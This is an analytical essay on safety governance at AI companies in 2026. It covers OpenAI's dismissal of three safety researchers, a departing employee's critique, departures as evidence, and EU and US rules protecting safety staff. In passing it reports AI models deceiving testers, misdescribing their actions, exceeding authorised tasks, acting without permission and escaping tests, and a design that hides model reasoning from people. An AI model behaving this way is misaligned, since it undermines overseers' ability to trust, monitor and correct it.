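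Hirschman would have called this voice, and employees at other companies used it too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. One problem with resigning is that a company can replace one person and carry on, which employees avoid by acting together across several companies.

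### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak worked on the safety team and the other two on alignment. The company said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this, and wrote in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI that the company's statements about the case had discouraged open disagreement (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

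Part of the dispute concerns METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that after the July break-in, OpenAI let METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the visitors. He said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.

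The Wall Street Journal later published a fuller version of the company's case, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises. A September article had described the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, reportedly with automatic deletion turned on. The company suspected them of passing on details of its model designs. All three deny breaking any rules.

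A company can reasonably protect its designs, and the disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers shared. But the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible to people, so they would have wanted outside experts to know about a design that hides it. They may have broken the rules to reduce a danger, in which case both sides would be partly right. Outsiders had similar difficulty judging Google's 2021 dismissal of Margaret Mitchell for taking documents out of the company.

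Whatever the truth, the case probably affects the remaining staff. Anyone who works with outside evaluators regularly has to decide how much to tell them, and now knows that a mistake could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what evaluators may see and letting someone outside the managers' chain of command judge alleged breaches. In April 2024, the company had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

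### David Robinson's essay

Later in October, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped write the framework that the Preparedness team applied, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear.

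There is a good argument for iterative deployment. Millions of users find faults that no test would reveal, and a company that fixes them early learns how to make its next model safer. This works as long as the mistakes are small enough to correct. Robinson thinks AI systems are getting too powerful for this approach, because a company that loses control of one might not be able to correct the mistake.

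Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, which use several layers of protection so that no single mistake causes a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on safety in either industry. There may have been some he never met, but his job would have brought him into contact with many of the people responsible for safety. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

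Hiring such people would probably help with methods, such as working out in advance how several small failures could combine, but it would not ensure that anyone listened to them. Boeing had more than 1,000 engineers with the legal power to refuse approval, and many still reported pressure from managers. Robinson argued, in a passage quoted by Business Today, that the problem lay deeper than specific rules or new laws. Yet American nuclear plants, one of his models, have had to follow a federal rule that protects the authority of their quality staff.

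Robinson also considered staying. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have fought for change from the inside, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast. Ethics staff at other technology companies had described much the same problem in interviews with researchers.

### The models OpenAI held back

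Some evidence supported OpenAI's reply to Robinson. In early August 2026, the company slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities and told the White House about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Astra came out on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that the company had greatly strengthened the protections against misuse.

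The framework that the Preparedness team had applied still delayed a launch just after OpenAI reorganised or disbanded the team, which is evidence that the work did not simply stop. But the delay lasted only about four weeks from the day it became public, and OpenAI released a model that had crossed the company's highest threshold.

The clearer example came on 28 September, when OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the new model behaved deceptively more often than the previous one and sometimes described its actions inaccurately, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) quotes the company's verdict in its title.

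The decision was expensive, since OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the reasons. The cancellation of a flagship product and Jain's public role suggest that OpenAI was not ignoring its safety staff.

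However, customers don't want software that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interests roughly aligned. Ethics staff at other companies had also been most successful when a flaw made the product worse for its users. A model that customers loved but safety staff wanted to stop would be a harder test. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and if executives already agreed with its advice, the episode shows little about what happens when they disagree.

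OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the late summer while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. OpenAI reportedly halted the training of some of its most advanced models again in late September. The companies gave up time and computing power for these pauses, which makes them more convincing than a statement of principle. But the pauses did not stop development as a whole. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

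Christiano's return also counts in OpenAI's favour. In September 2026, more than five years after leaving, he joined the board of its non-profit and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company handles risk and can delay a release. He also became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (2026). After the Texas City explosion, investigators asked BP to appoint a director with specialist knowledge of safety.

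In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and he roughly estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He argued that people should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The statement makes it difficult to present his appointment as approval or to portray him later as satisfied, and his resignation would attract a lot of attention. Still, he has one vote on the non-profit's board, and the committee's power matters only if its members use it against executives' wishes.

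### What does a departure prove?

Kokotajlo estimated that a team of about 30 lost about 14 people in 2024, which can be roughly compared with ordinary turnover. If each person had a 15% chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others, the team would lose four or five on average, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 25,000. If the normal rate at a fast-growing AI company were 30%, the chance would be about 1 in 25. Normal turnover therefore looks like a poor explanation for the losses. But Kokotajlo had already left when he made the estimate, and colleagues do not leave independently, because part of a team often follows a respected manager to a competitor.

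The departures in 2026 are harder to interpret. Heidecke, Achiam and ethics chief Chloé Bakalar all left OpenAI within a short time, but ETV Bharat also lists the chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer and several other senior people with no safety role who had left or changed jobs. Without knowing how many safety leaders and other executives OpenAI had, nobody can say that safety leaders were leaving at a higher rate.

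How much a resignation reveals about a company also depends on what the person objects to. Suppose that a public resignation over safety is three times as likely in a given year at a careless company as at a careful one. Someone who thought the company equally likely to be either should, after such a resignation, put the chance that it is careless at 75%. But a researcher who thinks that nobody should be building such systems might resign from even the most careful company in the world, and that resignation should hardly change the estimate. Coxon's complaint about a race is partly of this kind, while Leike's complaint about computing power concerned one company's choices. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, objected to advertising in ChatGPT and doubted that the company would keep its promises about it. Her departure is little evidence about catastrophic risk. Geoffrey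 Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and said that Google had acted very responsibly.

It is even harder to interpret the departures of employees who said nothing. From at least 2019, departing OpenAI employees stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. For many, those shares were most of their pay. The terms became public in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign and described them to a journalist. OpenAI then dropped them. So for about five years, employees who left quietly may have been content, or may have been unable to afford to speak. Kokotajlo had been ready to give up most of his family's wealth, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

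Wealth from shares can also make it easier to resign. OpenAI recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion, ETV Bharat reported. A researcher who has just sold several million dollars' worth can afford to leave on principle or to stop working. A new colleague whose shares have not yet vested would lose far more by resigning.

Departures are also harder to interpret when researchers leave for a competitor. Leike and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Each move reduced one company's safety staff but not the number of safety researchers in the industry. A single move may just reflect a better salary, but a steady pattern of moves in one direction is more informative, because safety researchers know better than most outsiders which company gives them the computing power and influence to do their work. In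 2024, most safety researchers who moved between these two companies went to Anthropic.

Counting departures also misses warnings from people who stay. According to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives about weaknesses in security and model monitoring, some of them before the company's agents escaped from their tests. If that is right, employees who kept working at OpenAI gave warnings before the most important failure of the year, and a list of resignations would not show those warnings.

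## Legal protection for safety roles in technology companies, 2018 to 2026

No American law requires an AI company to have a head of safety or restricts how it can remove one. The European Union has protected a comparable role since its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018. Apart from consent orders such as Meta's, the strongest protection for internal critics at technology companies comes from Europe.

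### Data protection officers

The GDPR requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation on the law, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator. Article 38 bars the employer from telling the officer how to do this work. It also requires the employer to provide the necessary resources and let the officer report directly to "the highest management level". The officer must not be "dismissed or penalised" for doing the job, but has no power to stop a product.

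Under the GDPR, an employer can still remove a data protection officer for other reasons, including a reorganisation. Leistritz, a German engineering company, gave its head of legal affairs that role in February 2018. That July it gave her notice because it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. German law is stricter than the GDPR and allows such a dismissal only for a serious reason, and the German courts did not think a reorganisation qualified. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may keep stricter rules, as long as those rules don't protect an officer who is unfit for the job. In a country without a stricter rule, a company that closes the post in a genuine reorganisation probably breaks no law.

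The court ruled on conflicts of interest in February 2023. X-FAB Dresden, a chip maker, had removed an officer who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The court held that an officer may not hold a second role that involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data, and left the German courts to apply this to the works council. In 2022, Berlin's regulator had fined an online retail company €525,000 because its officer was supposed to check how two firms handled its data but also managed both firms. A similar rule for AI safety would probably prohibit a post like OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety.

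In 2023, 25 European regulators questioned organisations and their data protection officers about the officers' role and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, reported in January 2024 that most officers had clear tasks and took no instructions on how to do them. But some lacked time or money, had conflicting duties, or did not report to top management. The results are encouraging, but they are self-reported by the organisations and officers. A lack of instructions also does not prove that an officer is independent, because an officer who never objects would also receive few.

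### Compliance officers at the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers more of what an integrity team does. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Article 41 requires them to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Its head reports directly to the management body, usually the board, which must approve the head's removal in advance. The company must also give regulators the head's name, so regulators should notice if that person is replaced.

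This is close to the EU's rule for bank risk officers and has the same weakness, since the directors can agree to the removal. Multinationals have a further problem because the company that legally provides an American platform in Europe is often an Irish subsidiary, and the directors who protect the head of compliance may owe their own positions to the American parent.

There is little evidence on how Article 41 works in practice. Auditors check each platform's compliance every year, but the platform chooses and pays them. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly because the paid blue checkmark misled users about who had been verified. X, then called Twitter, had launched paid verification in 2022, just before three of its senior compliance and security officers resigned. By 2025 the Act required X to have a compliance function,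 but outsiders can't tell whether it objected to the checkmark and managers didn't listen, or whether it never objected.

### The EU's code for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society, but it doesn't create a protected safety post. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

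Signatories of the code promise to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the company and to give those people "appropriate resources", including staff, money, information and computing power. Jan Leike's complaint when he left OpenAI was about computing power. The code sets no minimum, so a company could argue that a very small share of its computing power was appropriate.

The code also describes an arrangement that would meet the promise. One executive, for example a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages these risks and has no responsibility for research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the process works. To follow this model, OpenAI would need someone other than its vice-president of research and safety to do the monitoring.

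Signatories must describe these responsibilities in their safety frameworks and send any update to the EU's AI Office within five working days. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission's power to fine model developers under the Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The code does not give directors a say in removing the executive who monitors the risks.

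### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe how it is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure its staff follow the framework. Each company chooses its own practices, and SB 53 doesn't require a safety budget or a reporting line to the board.

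Once a company publishes its framework, however, it must comply with it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. The maximum fines in the EU are 2% of worldwide revenue ($400 million for the same developer) for breaking the rules on data protection officers, 3% ($600 million) for a model developer under the AI Act, and 6% ($1.2 billion) under the Digital Services Act.

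New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that the final version copies California's language on internal governance. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can require companies to report or publish more. That office could ask them to disclose whom their safety staff report to and who sets the safety budget.

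Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act protected whistleblowers and required outside audits, but the final version does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The loss of the whistleblower rules may matter less than it seems. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that state laws generally protect only reports of illegal conduct, but names New York as an exception.

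### Protection for people who give warnings

SB 53 protects individual employees more than the posts they hold. A developer may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a danger, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection covers staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

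The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise the catastrophic threshold as too high. It does exclude many serious dangers, but an employee who reports a broken rule doesn't have to meet it. If a company promised in its framework to test every model for two months and then tested one for a week, its safety staff could report the shortened test without predicting any deaths.

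If an employee shows in court that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 also requires the company to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This would help employees in the many disputes where the company gives a different reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe one such dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her, because harm to children does not usually fit its definition of a catastrophic risk.

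SB 53 protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover a safety researcher who takes a concern to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR, whose contacts with OpenAI's staff became part of the dispute over the October 2026 dismissals.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must give each whistleblower monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. Washington Mutual's executives could drop their risk officer from the board's agenda, but an AI company's executives would break the law if they kept these reports from directors. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the law's protections but welcomed the secure channel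 and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

### The federal whistleblower bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger was not catastrophic and the company had broken no law. It would also protect former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

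Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could still leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second omission could be serious, because state laws are what make a company's published framework binding in the United States.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as the whistleblower bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, reported that Congress still had to negotiate the defence bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will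 have to be reintroduced.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft was later split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in September. Lori Trahan, who released the draft with Obernolte, said through her office that the plan would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Safety staff could gain or lose from that, depending on how much of SB 53 Congress kept.

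### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and "empower an internal team" to make sure that the monitoring works and that any problems get fixed. Each will also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee will receive reports from the staff and the auditors.

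On paper, that gives safety staff a better route to the board than either state law requires. But the quoted terms do not cover who hires or dismisses the head of the internal team, or whether the team can delay a release.

At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies, with SpaceX in xAI's place, agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board is weaker, as each company "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance (CNA, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

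The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could perhaps treat a broken public commitment as deceiving consumers, but a promise to "aim" for a meeting is hard to break. Duball also notes that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors.

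The companies will also hire their own auditors. After Enron, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditors at listed companies. The accord's board committees could take on this responsibility without waiting for a law.

### Moving the testers under the lobbyists

An invented example shows how much these rules differ. Early in 2027, a large AI developer moves its 40 model testers from an executive who reports to the chief executive to its head of lobbying. Google had moved its AI responsibility staff in a similar direction in September 2026. The invented company runs a very large platform in the EU and has signed the EU code and the White House accord.

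| Instrument | Board approval? | Notice to a regulator? | Publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 38 | No | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Only to remove the head of compliance | Only if that head changes | No |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, if the framework's description of responsibilities changes | Not of the move itself |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, with a justification, if the move materially changes the framework |
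| RAISE Act | No | No, unless the new office requires it | An updated framework, if the change is material |
| Federal whistleblower bill, if passed | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No |

The two European laws protect particular officers, so they would matter only if the company moved those officers too. Article 41 requires the head of compliance to report directly to the management body, which would prevent the company from putting that person under the chief lobbyist.

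Under SB 53, whether a company must disclose that it has moved its safety testers depends on how it wrote its framework. If the framework says that the testers report to an executive outside lobbying and product development, the company has to publish and justify the change. If it mentions only "appropriate internal governance", the company can probably move the team without telling anyone. SB 53 therefore puts the heaviest duties on the companies that promise the most, and a careful lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. New York's new office could correct this by requiring every developer to publish who its safety testers report to.

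Under the EU code, the AI Office would receive notice of the move, but putting a chief lobbyist in charge of monitoring risk might still fit the code's recommended structure. Under that structure, the executive who monitors risk should not run research or product development, and a chief lobbyist runs neither. This separation addresses pressure to launch, but a lobbyist has a different reason to dislike a finding that an AI model is dangerous.

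The accord would leave the testers' new boss in place, but the independent board committee should still receive their reports. If the committee met the testers without the chief lobbyist, it could find out whether the move had changed what they could say.

### Paperwork and silence

An executive might object that compulsory roles become a formality. Meyer and Rowan's argument about offices that exist for show predicts this, and some European data protection officers seem to fit the pattern. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though the law required it to have a chief risk officer.

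A legal duty can still be useful to a company's employees. The consent order helped Twitter's security staff because its requirements were specific. An AI tester could make similar use of a rule requiring the company to give testers four weeks with the finished model, because anyone can check the dates. A duty to have "appropriate" governance would give the tester much less to cite. But specific rules go out of date faster, which is a real drawback when models change every few months.

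The other objection is that legal duties discourage people from writing their concerns down. Under SB 53, a memo warning that the company has ignored its own framework is also evidence of a violation. Companies respond to this kind of risk. In an antitrust case in August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants. Google had trained employees in what not to write and automatically deleted many of their chat messages after a day. The case wasn't about safety, but the same habits would make it harder for engineers to notice a pattern such as the shuttle's O-ring damage.

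SB 53 offsets some of this pressure. Staff can report anonymously, and because their reports go to directors every quarter, a written warning is harder to ignore than a remark in a meeting. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from California's public records law. But the company's lawyers still have a reason to prefer that staff raise concerns by phone rather than in writing.

Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and, unlike the FAA, does not regulate aviation. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar arrangement for AI companies could reduce the penalty when staff promptly recorded a problem and managers fixed it, but keep the full penalty when managers knew about a problem and did not fix it.
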